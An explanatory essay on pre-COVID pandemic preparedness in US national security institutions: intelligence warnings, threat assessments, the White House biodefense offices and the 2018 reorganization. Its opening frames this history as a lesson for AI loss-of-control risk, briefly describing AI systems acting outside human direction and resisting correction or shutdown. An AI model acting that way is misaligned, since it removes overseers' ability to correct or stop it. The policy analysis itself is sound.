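# Pandemic preparedness in national security institutions before COVID-19, and what the record implies for AI loss-of-control risk

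## How disease became a national security matter

Pandemic preparedness means the plans, staff, stocks, laboratories and legal powers that a state puts in place before an outbreak to detect the disease early and limit it. For about two decades before COVID-19, officials in the United States and Britain treated it partly as a question of national security, in the same documents as terrorism and war. Those documents repeatedly named a pandemic or a biological attack as a serious danger. *A National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2015), a report by the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, a group of former senior officials of both parties, counted four national commissions that did so between 1999 and 2008 in the United States alone. Yet both countries were badly prepared when a pandemic came. Their failure is harder to explain because both had been rated as well prepared. The Council on Foreign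 Relations, an American foreign policy institute, noted in 2020 that they had scored among the highest in a 2019 international index of health security and then struggled.

People who study AI risk cite this history because governments now hear similar warnings about loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop them. Chatham House, a British policy institute, compared three past crises for lessons about AI and called the response to COVID-19 "the failure mode that AI crisis governance must avoid".

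### Who does what in the United States

National security institutions assess threats to a state and coordinate responses to them. They include security councils, intelligence agencies, defense ministries and their attached offices. Health departments have traditionally not been part of this group, but an outbreak in the United States involves both kinds of institution.

| Body | Where it sits | Main duty |
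|---|---|---|
| National Security Council (NSC) staff | White House | Coordinates departments on security matters for the president |
| Director of National Intelligence | Head of the intelligence community (17 agencies in 2020) | Reports on threats to the president and Congress |
| National Center for Medical Intelligence | Defense Intelligence Agency, Department of Defense | Forecasts health dangers to troops and to the country |
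| Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) | Cabinet department | Leads the public health and medical side of a federal response |
| Preparedness office (ASPR) | HHS | Advises the health secretary, sends out medical teams, develops and buys emergency drugs and vaccines |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | HHS | Tracks cases, issues guidance, typically develops the test for a new pathogen |
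| Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) | Department of Homeland Security | Leads the overall federal response to emergencies and disasters |

The least familiar of these is the medical intelligence center at Fort Detrick in Maryland. In *Medical Intelligence Center Monitors Health Threats* (Pellerin, 2012), its director at the time, the Air Force colonel and physician Anthony Rizzo, explained that the center has to be early and so must accept less certainty than the CDC, which has to be right. In April 2009, two months before the World Health Organization and the CDC declared an H1N1 influenza pandemic, the center predicted one in a paper for senior policymakers. But most of its products start out classified, and few people outside the Defense Department paid it much attention. Adam Schiff, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee during its review of the COVID-19 period, wrote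 that the center lacked the profile "needed to command the attention" of the NSC or Congress.

One reason a pandemic falls between these bodies is that the first signs of a new disease almost always come from public health authorities and their unclassified reports, as Schiff also pointed out. Intelligence officers can report what a foreign government is hiding, but disease is not mainly their subject.

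Federal command is also divided. Denigan-Macauley's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), testimony for the office that audits federal programs for Congress, explains that HHS leads the medical response and FEMA leads the response as a whole. This is workable in a hurricane, where medicine is one part of a larger job, but in a pandemic the emergency is itself medical, so both agencies have a claim to run the response. Responsibility was unclear within HHS, too. When the department brought Americans home from abroad and quarantined them in early 2020, it was unclear which of its agencies was in charge of infection control, and the confusion put the returnees, federal staff and nearby communities at risk.

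The federal government has also funded its response to outbreaks differently from its response to disasters such as hurricanes. After a hurricane, the president can draw on funds under the Stafford Act, the main disaster relief law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. National Health Security*, presidents did not invoke the act for the H1N1, Ebola or Zika outbreaks, so each time Congress had to vote extra funds for most of the federal response.

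### From germ weapons to influenza

The division of labor between the military and civilian agencies dates to 1969, when the United States ended the offensive biological weapons program it had run since 1943. The program had also worked on defenses against Soviet weapons. When it ended, the Department of Defense gave up the lead in biodefense, or protection against biological threats, which in older usage mainly meant deliberate attacks. Natural disease became the responsibility of civilian agencies, which, according to the Blue Ribbon Study Panel, either did not try to lead or tried and failed. In 1977 President Carter ordered the federal health department to produce a national strategy for pandemic influenza. Its successor, HHS, inherited the task in 1980 but could not get the other departments to agree on a strategy. President George W. Bush eventually took the task away from HHS, and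 the White House published the strategy in 2005, 28 years after Carter's order.

Fear of deliberate attack revived official interest in disease in the 1990s. Soviet defectors described a program that had kept producing weaponized biological agents by the thousands of tons long after Moscow signed the treaty banning them. South Africa had also kept an arsenal. President Clinton had White House staff examine how realistic various biological scenarios were and how well the country could defend itself against attacks and natural outbreaks. Natural disease was also becoming a foreign policy concern, largely because of AIDS. A presidential directive of June 1996 called for a more focused policy on infectious disease, and in January 2000 the UN Security Council held a session on AIDS in Africa. The preface to Noah and Fidas's *The Global Infectious Disease Threat and Its Implications for the United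 States* (2000), an estimate by the US intelligence community, mentions both the directive and the session and calls disease a "nontraditional threat".

Investment then declined until the fall of 2001, when letters containing anthrax spores arrived at news organizations and Senate offices within weeks of the September 11 attacks. The spores, which had come from a US Army laboratory, killed five people. Congress passed a bioterrorism preparedness act in 2002 and the Project BioShield Act, which pays for medicines against such attacks, in 2004. Federal funding for hospital preparedness exceeded $500 million in both 2003 and 2004. That funding later fell by half as appropriators turned to other priorities, according to *Reforming and Strengthening ASPR* (2021), a Senate HELP Committee policy brief by Senator Richard Burr.

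SARS, a respiratory disease caused by a previously unknown coronavirus, showed in 2003 how much harm a disease could do without an attacker. It had emerged in China the year before and reached nearly thirty countries. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, 8,098 people fell ill, 774 died, and the world economy lost $40 billion in six months. In 2005 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that severe influenza could infect 200 million people in the United States alone, kill two million of them, and reduce national output by about 5 percent. The White House published its influenza strategy the same year.

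After Hurricane Katrina wrecked hospitals and supply lines along the Gulf Coast in 2005, Congress responded in 2006 with the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act. The law settled, on paper, who was in charge by giving HHS the lead in public health emergencies. It also created the post of assistant secretary for preparedness and response, whose office is now the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR). In ASPR's *Recognizing 20 Years of the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026), the office's principal deputy assistant secretary describes the law's aim as unity of command.

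Officials outside the preparedness office led the response to the next two emergencies. When H1N1 influenza spread in 2009, the Senate had not yet confirmed a health secretary, so the secretary of homeland security, Janet Napolitano, took charge. Her department followed some of its plans and dropped others that it had already rehearsed. It had limited success, and the White House then took over. ASPR concedes that the virus overwhelmed state and local health departments. In 2014, during the West African Ebola epidemic, which killed about 11,000 people, President Obama passed over the preparedness office and named a separate coordinator, Ron Klain, at the White House. Burr's brief says that choice violated the "letter and spirit" of the 2006 law. The Blue Ribbon Study Panel was less sure that the law settled the matter, because it covers preparedness and response but gives nobody authority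 over intelligence, prevention or the rest of biodefense. The panel's reading seems better.

Ebola led to new funding for preparedness abroad. The United States and about thirty partners launched the Global Health Security Agenda in 2014 to help poorer countries detect outbreaks, and it received more than $1 billion over five years.

### Deliberate attack and natural outbreak

Security planners sort dangers by whether anyone intends them. In *Natural Hazards and National Security*, Omand (2021) calls a danger a "threat" if there is human agency behind it and a "hazard" if it comes from nature. David Omand, who once ran the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, says the distinction matters in practice because an attacker studies the defenses and changes plans to get around them. A virus can mutate, but it does not do so deliberately. Unfortunately, the two categories attract different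 people. Omand writes that in the decade before COVID-19, planners in both countries were preoccupied with hostile states, terrorists and cyberattacks.

American institutions reflected that preference. In 2007 Congress created the post of White House coordinator for weapons of mass destruction. President Bush left it empty, and President Obama's first appointee worked far more on nuclear weapons than on biological ones. Other biosecurity work was split among several NSC units. Intelligence officers classed pandemics as "soft" rather than "hard" threats, and Schiff argued that this would not change until the agencies changed their career incentives.

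Budgets show the same division, though less sharply. The Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University, which tracks federal health security spending, puts large natural epidemics in a separate category. But its analysis of the 2019 budget request, *Proposed FY2019 federal budget cuts health security funding by 4%*, attributes by far the largest share, 56 percent, to programs that serve many kinds of emergency. A public health laboratory is useful whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate, and HHS has a legal duty to respond to both. The split therefore mattered most among the people who set priorities and advised presidents, and no one oversaw both sides. The United States spent almost $80 billion on biodefense between 2001 and 2014, according to the Homeland Security Digital Library's *U.S. Falls Dangerously Short on Biodefense*. At the end of that period, the Blue Ribbon Study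 Panel could find no comprehensive strategy, unified budget or single official in charge.

### The argument over the security label

Scholars of international relations call it "securitization" when officials present a problem as a danger to the state and claim unusual powers or resources for it on that basis. Opinion is divided on whether disease should be handled this way.

The case for treating disease as a national security matter is mostly about attention and money. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that new diseases have killed far more people than terrorism has, while counterterrorism has received far more funding. Omand adds that COVID-19 did more economic and social damage than any terrorist or cyberattack could have done, and that it interfered directly with defense, including the crewing of submarines. If national security means that citizens can get on with normal life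 in confidence, pandemics count as a security matter. Some evidence suggests that the label works in an emergency. Chatham House reports that British policymakers framed COVID-19 as a security threat and could then use resources that were otherwise unavailable.

The wider definition also raises a worry about who takes over. Omand, who favors it, asks whether the public would suspect the armed forces of mission creep. Secrecy is another problem, because a health department in Ohio cannot act on a classified forecast unless someone writes a version it is allowed to read. Dahl (2020), in *Warnings Unheeded, Again*, recalls that after September 11 American leaders gave intelligence agencies largely unchecked powers of domestic surveillance, which caused a scandal and added little to the country's safety. Officials may also underfund ordinary public health while they fund defenses against exotic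 attacks. There is some evidence of this. In 2006 Congress required HHS to build a network for sharing health data in near real time, and in 2023 Denigan-Macauley reported that the department still had not done so.

Before COVID-19, calling disease a security matter often changed rather little about what governments did, although both sides tend to assume otherwise. In 2018 the foreign ministers of the Group of Seven agreed that epidemics deserve the same attention as other serious threats, but that year fewer than half of all countries met their existing obligations to be able to detect and contain an outbreak. American funding rose after the anthrax letters and again after Ebola, but the security label did not sustain it in the years between.

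### Strategic warning, tactical warning and receptivity

In intelligence studies, strategic warning is notice that a kind of event is likely or dangerous, without details of when, where or in what form it might occur. Tactical warning is notice that a particular event is under way or imminent. Receptivity is decision-makers' willingness to listen to a warning and act on it.

An electrician who tells a landlord that the wiring in an old building could start a fire is giving strategic warning. A tenant who calls to report smoke coming from a socket is giving tactical warning. Receptivity is whether the landlord responds to these warnings, by paying to replace the wiring after the first, or by answering the phone, believing the tenant and calling the fire brigade after the second.

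Erik Dahl, who studies intelligence failures, argues that before disasters such as Pearl Harbor, September 11 and COVID-19, there was plenty of strategic warning but too little tactical warning until late, and leaders were slow to listen. Other experts deny that the pandemic was an intelligence failure, because the agencies had warned of one for years. Dahl replies in Just Security's *Lessons from COVID-19* that general warnings seldom lead busy people to act. In January 2019, Director of National Intelligence Dan Coats warned of a pandemic in the same assessment as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, great power competition and environmental change, and a policymaker would have had trouble deciding which to act on first.

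This argument is persuasive for plots, since nobody can arrest a hijacker on the basis of a general forecast, but it is weaker for disease. A government that knows only that a pandemic will come some day can still buy masks, fund laboratories and decide which department will be in charge. These preparations take years and tactical warning comes too late to begin them, so they have to rest on strategic warning alone. American intelligence agencies had been giving that warning in writing since at least 2000.

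## Pandemics in US intelligence forecasts and security strategies

The January 2000 warning came in a National Intelligence Estimate, the most formal joint judgment that US intelligence agencies produce. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint and long-range assessments, released an unclassified version as NIE 99-17D. The estimate covered the 20 years to 2020.

Noah and Fidas, its main drafters, expected infectious disease to endanger Americans at home and troops abroad, and to weaken governments in countries that mattered to the United States. They wrote mostly about HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. On influenza, they reported that epidemiologists generally considered another killer pandemic inevitable. They also cited CDC researchers' projections that an influenza epidemic infecting 15 percent of Americans would kill about 97,000 people within a year and leave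 314,000 needing hospital care, while one infecting 35 percent would kill about 227,000. The projections did not estimate how likely such an epidemic was.

The drafters did forecast the general course of disease. They thought steady progress unlikely and a complete stall somewhat less unlikely. In the scenario they considered most likely, the threat would worsen for about ten years and then ease a little. They made that forecast "barring the appearance of a deadly and highly infectious new disease", so it did not cover COVID-19, which came in the last year of their 20-year period. They came closer to anticipating it elsewhere, when they cited the US Institute of Medicine's opinion that the next major threat might be a previously unrecognized pathogen. They also noted that farming practices in Asia, particularly in China, had long helped new pandemic strains of influenza to emerge.

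Some of the more specific US intelligence forecasts were wrong. One was that Asia and the Pacific could have more HIV infections than Africa by 2010, but Africa still had several times as many that year.

The estimate makes no recommendations, which is normal because American intelligence analysts are supposed to describe dangers and leave policy to others. The closest it came to advice was a judgment that an effective global system for detecting and responding to outbreaks was probably at least a decade away, for lack of money and coordination.

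### Global Trends and the 2008 scenario

The SARS outbreak led US intelligence analysts to return to the subject of pandemics. In 2003 the National Intelligence Council described three possible futures for the virus: it might persist at a low level, spread to poor countries, or return to major centers of trade.

The council also publishes Global Trends, a series of public reports that began in 1997 and looks a decade or more ahead. The edition about the year 2020 came out in 2004. The intelligence news site Code and Dagger reviewed that edition after the pandemic, in *When US Intel Predicted a Future 2020, 'Pandemic' Got Short Rift*, and found relatively little interest in pandemics.

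People who credit the agencies with foresight usually cite the next edition, the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2025*, published in November 2008. A one-page box on page 75 described how a new, highly contagious respiratory illness could become a pandemic. It would probably start where many people live close to animals, as in much of China and Southeast Asia. Poor health monitoring would hide it at first, and weeks might pass before laboratories confirmed the danger. Travelers with mild symptoms or none would carry it to other continents despite travel restrictions, and new waves would come every few months. Stanford's Shorenstein APARC reprinted much of this passage in *APARC Fellow Thomas Fingar on the U.S. Intelligence Report that Warned* (2020) and called it "woefully accurate".

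Other parts of the box match COVID-19 less well. The analysts' leading candidate was a strain of bird flu such as H5N1, though they also named the SARS coronavirus as a possibility. In their worst case, tens of millions of Americans died, whereas COVID-19 killed about 1.2 million. The whole passage also assumes that a pandemic disease emerges by 2025, and the analysts did not estimate the probability of that.

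Readers in 2008 would also have found it hard to know how seriously to take the box, because the report did not rank a pandemic above or below the fictional scenario that begins on the next page. In that scenario, told through a letter dated February 2021, Chinese forces attack Indian warships near the Gulf of Oman and oil rises above $300 a barrel. By that date, a pandemic had occurred but no such naval clash had. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence led its announcement of the report with globalization and the rise of India and China (ODNI, 2008).

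Thomas Fingar, who chaired the council and oversaw the report, called it in the preface more a description of the factors likely to shape events than a prediction. In 2008 he offered the general advice that leaders who dislike where a trend is heading should adopt policies to change it. In 2020 he told Shorenstein APARC that he had wanted policymakers to think past the end of their own administration.

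In Global Trends 2040, published in 2021, the council admitted that earlier editions had imagined pandemics but "lacked a full picture of the breadth and depth" of the disruption (quoted in Code and Dagger). COVID-19 killed far fewer people than the council's 2008 worst case, yet the council called it the greatest single global disruption since the Second World War. The analysts had overestimated how many people a disease would have to kill before it stopped normal life.

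### Pandemics in the national security strategies

The National Security Strategy, which the White House sends to Congress, sets out what an administration considers dangerous and what it intends to do. Intelligence analysts, by contrast, avoid recommending policy.

Pandemics appeared in these strategies under presidents of both parties. President George W. Bush's 2006 strategy listed HIV/AIDS and avian influenza among the problems that globalization had made worse, and suggested that traditional public health methods might not be enough. President Obama's 2010 strategy called for quick detection and containment of outbreaks with pandemic potential. In 2015, after Ebola, the Obama White House listed severe global outbreaks among eight top risks to American interests, along with attacks on the homeland and the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

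President Trump's strategy of December 2017 went further in one respect, with a separate passage on biological threats and pandemics in the part about protecting the homeland. The passage treated deliberate attacks, accidents and natural outbreaks together. The White House's three priorities were to detect and contain outbreaks at their source, support medical innovation, and improve the emergency response at home. The last of these included public health measures to limit the spread of disease and extra medical care for a surge of patients, both of which became urgent in early 2020.

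Compared with any of the intelligence forecasts, the 2017 National Security Strategy is better evidence that the White House knew what kind of preparation a pandemic required. But the strategy set no deadlines or budgets for its pandemic priorities and did not assign them to particular departments. The 2018 National Biodefense Strategy filled in some of the detail.

### Page 21 of the 2019 threat assessment

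The annual threat assessment was the warning members of Congress were most likely to see. From 2006 the director of national intelligence customarily presented it at public hearings, with an unclassified text. It regularly covered infectious disease, sometimes in specific terms. In 2013 Director James Clapper said that a new, easily transmitted respiratory pathogen that killed or incapacitated more than 1 percent of its victims would probably cause suffering worldwide in less than six months. In 2018 Director Dan Coats said that the coronavirus that causes Middle East respiratory syndrome and two strains of bird flu had pandemic potential if they began to spread efficiently between people.

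Coats presented the last assessment before COVID-19, ODNI's *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community* (2019), to the Senate Intelligence Committee on January 29, 2019. Its warning about disease is on page 21 of 42, under "Human Security", the last of ten global topics. The main paragraph warns that Americans, like everyone else, "will remain vulnerable" to the next influenza pandemic or another large outbreak of contagious disease, and that such an outbreak could cause death and disability on a massive scale, damage the world economy and strain international resources. Recent improvements in global health security may not be enough, it adds, because the agencies expected rapid urbanization, long humanitarian crises, settlement of new land, travel and trade, and climate change to make outbreaks more frequent.

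Of the three bullets that follow, one is about disease in Venezuela and the Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, another is about stalled progress against malaria, and the last says that closer contact between people and animals has increased the risk of transmission. None mentions a coronavirus.

All this takes up less than a page. The section on weapons of mass destruction runs from page 8 to page 10, and the survey of countries and regions begins on page 24 and fills the rest of the document. A busy reader might read only the foreword, which opens with China and Russia and comes closest to mentioning pandemics in half a sentence about states facing "growing public health and environmental threats". Coats cautioned that the order of topics did not necessarily show their importance, but the text offered no other ranking, so readers had little except order and length to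 judge by.

The intelligence chiefs and senators did not discuss pandemics at all in the hearing's open session, according to a review of the transcript in Code and Dagger's *Intelligence Chiefs' 2019 Warning About the 'Next Flu Pandemic'*. Coats concentrated on what he called the Big Four: China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

The health paragraph is also vaguer than much of the text around it. The table compares it with four other judgments in the same assessment.

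| Subject | What the agencies judged | What a reader could watch |
|---|---|---|
| Contagious disease | The United States remains vulnerable, and outbreaks will become more frequent | The number of outbreaks, with no threshold for alarm |
| Iran's nuclear program | Iran is not doing the key work needed to make a nuclear device, and would need about a year to produce enough material for one | Whether that year gets shorter |
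| North Korea | It is unlikely to give up all its nuclear weapons | Weapons tests and the outcome of talks |
| Chinese cyberattacks | China can disrupt a target such as a gas pipeline for days to weeks | Intrusions into those networks |
| Displaced people | Numbers will "almost certainly" stay near record highs | The annual count |

The health warning did not include even a rough probability, although the agencies used words such as "probably" and "almost certainly" in other judgments. It gave no timeframe beyond "the next" pandemic. It named no indicator, such as a cluster of unexplained pneumonia, that would show the danger had become immediate. It also did not identify any decision for Congress or the president to make, such as whether to buy more masks or pay for more laboratory capacity.

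The agencies can't reasonably be blamed for all of this. Nobody could have predicted the date, and analysts do not normally recommend purchases. Their job is also to study foreign threats, so they were poorly placed to report on American hospitals and stockpiles. Their wording reflects that focus, since one of the consequences they listed was more requests to the United States for help. But they could have given a probability and a list of warning signs, and both would have made the paragraph more useful.

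### The 2020 assessment and its missing hearing

The agencies prepared a similar warning for 2020. The director was due to present the new assessment to the House Intelligence Committee on February 12, but the hearing did not take place. In March, TIME reported, citing two senior officials who had read the final draft, that it again warned that the country was unprepared for a pandemic. By the magazine's count, similar warnings had appeared in each of the previous three years.

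The administration gave no public reason. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2020) wrote that officials had reportedly canceled the hearing so that intelligence testimony would not contradict White House messages. This is plausible, since the agencies and the president had publicly disagreed about North Korea and Russia, but it is unproven. ODNI later refused a Freedom of Information Act request for the text. At the time, no law required the director to publish an assessment or appear in public. Congress has since required an annual report.

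Cancelling the hearing probably did little to delay the response to COVID-19. By February 12 the outbreak in China was public knowledge, and officials were receiving more specific warnings about it. They would have learned nothing new about the virus from a draft that repeated the 2019 language. But members of Congress did lose a chance to ask the intelligence chiefs in public what the country should expect.

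### Did the agencies predict COVID-19?

In March 2020 President Trump called the virus an "unforeseen problem" that "came out of nowhere". Law & Crime's *DNI Warned a Year Ago That U.S. Was Vulnerable to Pandemic* (2020) contrasted those words with the 2019 assessment. The headline of Conger, Femia and Werrell's *Last year, the U.S. intelligence community warned of a coronavirus pandemic* went much further, although the assessment's paragraph on pandemics does not mention a coronavirus.

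Both claims blur the difference between naming a hazard and forecasting an event. Naming a hazard means saying that a kind of event can happen and will probably happen again some day. For example, "California has earthquakes" is true whether or not a major one strikes this year. A forecast states how likely an event is within a given period, so that people can later check whether the forecaster was right. A seismologist might forecast a 60 percent chance of a major earthquake in a particular area within 30 years.

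By this standard, the agencies repeatedly named the hazard but did not forecast the event. The 2019 judgment that the country "will remain vulnerable" would have been just as correct if no pandemic had come for another 50 years. The same is true of the 2000 statement that a killer influenza pandemic was only a matter of time. The 2008 scenario is far more detailed, but it describes what would follow if a pandemic began. Its resemblance to COVID-19 shows that the analysts had a valuable understanding of how respiratory diseases spread, but they did not know that a pandemic was coming.

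The historical record would have allowed a crude numerical forecast. Influenza pandemics began in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, which is four in roughly a century, or about 4 percent a year. If each year is independent, the chance of at least one in a decade is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34 percent. Most of those pandemics were much milder than the one in 1918. If only that one counts as severe, the rate falls to about 1 percent a year, or 10 percent a decade. Estimates based on one event are very uncertain, and a good analyst would adjust them for the growth of travel and of farming near wild animals. Even so, "perhaps one chance in ten of a severe pandemic within a decade" would have been more informative to Congress than "vulnerable".

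An annual probability this low also helps explain why the warning was easy to ignore. On the lower estimate, an official who read the assessment in any single year and did nothing had about a 99 percent chance of seeing no severe pandemic that year. Each year without one made the warning look more like routine language, although the danger had not fallen.

Trump's claim is still the less accurate of the two. The government could not have foreseen the particular virus or the month it emerged, but his own administration's strategy had listed the measures needed against an outbreak. A headline that changes "contagious disease" to "coronavirus" exaggerates a real warning.

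### Health in the assessments since the pandemic

After COVID-19, the agencies wrote more about disease for a time. The 2021 assessment covered the pandemic's effects in detail. According to KION, a California broadcaster, the agencies expected the economic damage to create or worsen instability in at least a few countries and perhaps many.

The fullest treatment is ODNI's *Dynamics Shaping Global Health Security In the Next Decade* (2023), a National Intelligence Estimate from December 2023 that the government released to the public the following April. It covers the period to 2033 and is more precise than the 2019 paragraph. It uses the agencies' standard terms for probability: climate and social change will "almost certainly" strain health resources, and weak health systems, public mistrust and conflict are "very likely" to make it harder for countries to respond. It identifies a new respiratory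 virus, such as an influenza virus or a coronavirus, as the most likely cause of a pandemic. It also gives three conditions that make a place especially vulnerable: frequent transmission of varied pathogens from animals to people, heavy travel and trade, and poor public health systems.

Governments can use these conditions to decide where to put laboratories and field staff. But the analysts say that nobody can predict when or where the next pandemic will emerge. They cite a study of outbreaks over 400 years, which suggested that the yearly probability of an extreme epidemic could triple in the coming decades, but give no estimate of their own for the ten years they cover. They were already worried that interest was fading, as donor governments moved money and attention to the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and to economic problems at home.

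The February 2024 annual assessment still had a section on health security, which warned that a new or returning pathogen could cause another devastating pandemic. The 2025 edition had no such section. Its two main parts covered criminals and terrorists, and four rival states: China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The 2026 assessment by the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) has no heading for health in its contents either, although it has one for AI. In the section on weapons of mass destruction, the Intelligence Community says that China, North Korea and Russia probably retain the ability to produce and use traditional pathogens and toxins, and that North Korea is still pursuing pathogens that cause highly infectious or contagious diseases. It also says that advances in biotechnology could lead to new biological threats or make an accidental release more likely. The assessment therefore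 still covers deliberate attacks and laboratory accidents, but it no longer has a section on natural outbreaks, which were the main subject of the health paragraph in 2019.

The foreword to the 2026 assessment defends a narrower list on the grounds that not every problem in the world directly threatens the United States or matters equally, so priorities are needed. This is a reasonable response to the crowding that made the 2019 warning easy to miss. But this way of selecting threats makes natural disease less likely to be included, because no hostile government is behind it. The assessment also concentrates on threats "primarily during the next year", and a severe pandemic is unlikely in any one year.

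## The White House biodefense offices and the 2018 reorganization

Intelligence agencies can warn of a pandemic, but someone in the White House has to get the departments to act on the warning. Since 1998, presidents of both parties have set up and closed offices for that job.

| Years | Office | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–2001 | Health and security office on President Clinton's NSC staff | The Bush administration abolished it |
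| After the 2001 anthrax letters, until 2009 | Revived office for biodefense and health, with five people | The Obama administration divided its work among other units |
| 2016–2018 | Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense, also on the NSC staff | National security adviser John Bolton merged it into a larger directorate |
| From 2018 | Counterproliferation and biodefense directorate | By 2023 the NSC staff again had a separate senior director for health security |
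| From 2023 | Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR), which Congress created by law | It had no staff from mid-2025 until July 2026 |

### Why the early offices kept closing

Kenneth Bernard, a physician and retired rear admiral in the US Public Health Service, ran the first two offices. He served on Clinton's NSC staff from August 1998 to January 2001 (Defense Science Board biography, 2023). The incoming Bush administration abolished his office. After the anthrax letters, Tom Ridge, Bush's homeland security adviser, called him back to reopen it (Roll Call, *White House preparedness for pandemic threat has faltered across four presidencies*, 2020).

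The Obama administration closed the office again in 2009, the year H1N1 influenza spread. Accounts differ on where its work went. Roll Call lists three NSC directorates, for resilience, international development and nonproliferation, and adds that none of them focused mainly on biodefense. Government Executive's *Ebola Returns Just as the White House Loses Its Top Biodefense Expert*, published in May 2018, mentions only two teams, one for resilience and one for weapons of mass destruction.

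Speaking to PBS NewsHour in March 2020, Bernard blamed the closures on how officials from the defense and state departments and the intelligence agencies thought about health, which they saw mainly as medical support for their own staff. He said nobody would close the NSC's Russia office because a new adviser had no interest in Russia, but each new foreign policy chief decided that Bernard's office was a health matter and sent it to HHS.

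Bernard had an obvious interest in the offices he ran, but the dates support his account. Each closure came soon after a new president or national security adviser arrived, and each revival followed a frightening outbreak or attack. But closing an office did not always end the work. The Obama White House launched the Global Health Security Agenda in 2014, when it had no health directorate.

### What the directorate did

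After the West African Ebola epidemic, the Obama White House set up the Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense. Beth Cameron, its first senior director, dates its creation to 2016 in her 2020 Washington Post article, *I ran the White House pandemic office. Trump closed it*. In some later summaries, the date is 2014.

The NSC staff is small, and most of its members are on loan from departments. It works mainly through a hierarchy of committees and does not run laboratories or buy masks itself. Specialists from the departments meet at the bottom level, deputy heads of departments above them, and cabinet members at the top. A directorate calls the lower-level meetings, finds out where departments disagree, and sends the disagreements up until they reach someone with the authority to settle them.

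When a traveler with a dangerous infection lands at an American airport, officials have to decide where to quarantine the traveler, whether a federal or a local agency will do the monitoring, and which hospital will take the case if it worsens. Officials had to make these decisions in a hurry during the Ebola epidemic, and the new directorate was supposed to make sure they were settled beforehand.

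Cameron compared the office to a smoke alarm. Her staff followed outbreaks with the health agencies and alerted senior officials when one looked unusual. Shortly before President Trump took office, they were watching H7N9 influenza in China, which killed many of the people it infected but did not spread easily from person to person. Earlier, they had followed a yellow fever outbreak in Angola that threatened to use up the world's limited supply of vaccine. The directorate reported to a senior response coordinator, the national security adviser and the homeland security adviser, so its warnings could reach senior officials quickly.

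The directorate also worked on the Global Health Security Agenda, which had grown to more than 60 countries by 2020. Officials assessed, for example, whether each country's laboratories could identify a pathogen and whether it had enough epidemiologists. They then used diplomacy to find money to fill the gaps.

### The 2016 playbook

The Obama administration left its successors a 69-page guide, the *Playbook for Early Response to High-Consequence Emerging Infectious Disease Threats*. Most of it consists of tables for officials to work through during an outbreak. Each table lists questions to ask, the agencies that should know the answers, and the decisions that follow. One set of tables covers outbreaks abroad, and another covers outbreaks that have reached the United States.

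The tables are arranged by stages of alarm, the lowest of which is normal operations. An "elevated threat" could be a cluster of cases of a new pathogen. Conditions that qualify as a "credible threat" include spread within a community and a single case imported into the United States, whether or not it has infected anyone else. The new coronavirus met that standard by January 21, 2020, when the CDC announced the first American case.

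At that stage the playbook directs officials to ask how confident they are that the affected country is finding its cases, and whether its government is sharing data openly. They then decide, among other things, whether to ask Congress for money, whether to screen travelers, and whether drug and vaccine makers need legal protection. The notes recommend deciding about money early and having planners prepare options for a worsening outbreak as soon as possible.

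The playbook's choice of diseases was good. Novel coronaviruses are on its list of pathogens that should cause heightened concern, and SARS and MERS are in the top tier with influenza. Its numbers were less useful. For a virulent new influenza strain, it gives a range of 700,000 to 1.4 billion deaths worldwide, which is far too wide for planning.

The playbook's larger weakness was that its international tables, which grew out of the Ebola epidemic, assume an outbreak in a country that lacks the means to handle it. Many of the decisions are about American help, such as when to send a disaster assistance team, which had little bearing on an outbreak in China. The playbook was also never meant to replace the departments' own operating plans. An official who followed it in January 2020 would have asked good questions early but would still have needed tests and masks.

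Officials briefed the Trump administration on the playbook during its first year. The new team shelved it and forgot about it, according to Politico reporting quoted in SEJ's *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026).

### May 2018

The directorate survived the change of president in 2017. Cameron stayed until March of that year. Her successor was Tim Ziemer, a retired rear admiral who had run the President's Malaria Initiative under Bush and Obama.

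Bolton became national security adviser in April 2018 and began to shrink the NSC staff. The homeland security adviser, Tom Bossert, who had called for a comprehensive biodefense strategy, left the day after Bolton arrived. Ziemer's last day was May 8, according to The Independent's *Top White House official in charge of pandemic response exits* (2018). The Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an Ebola outbreak the same day.

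The White House did not replace Ziemer. Two members of the team moved to the unit for weapons of mass destruction, and another official's position moved to the unit for international organizations. Andrea Hall, the senior director for weapons of mass destruction and biodefense, took over the remaining staff and the unfinished national biodefense strategy. Hall knew the subject and had worked in the office next to Ziemer's. In July Tim Morrison took charge of the combined unit, the counterproliferation and biodefense directorate.

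An NSC spokesman told reporters that Ziemer had left "on the warmest terms", while a person familiar with the reorganization said he "was basically pushed out". That week the administration also asked Congress to cancel $252 million left over from the Ebola epidemic. Luciana Borio, who handled medical preparedness on Ziemer's team, had just said at Emory University that pandemic influenza was the country's leading health security concern and that she feared the country was not ready for it.

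### Dissolved or merged

The reorganization attracted little public attention until COVID-19. In March 2020 Cameron wrote that the White House had dissolved the office and that its absence had contributed to a sluggish response. Three days later Tim Morrison (2020) replied in *No, the White House didn’t ‘dissolve’ its pandemic response office*.

Morrison argued that Bolton had combined three directorates with overlapping work: one for arms control and nonproliferation, one for terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, and one for global health and biodefense. The NSC staff had quadrupled since the Clinton years to nearly 400 people, and officials of both parties thought it too large. Morrison said that putting related experts together made the unit stronger, and he credited it with the 2018 biodefense strategy, an order to modernize influenza vaccines, and the coordination of American help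 against Ebola in Congo. In *The Truth About the Charge That Trump ‘Eliminated’ White House Pandemic Office* (Lucas, 2020), he added that the merger had removed layers of reporting and that no staff member had lost a position.

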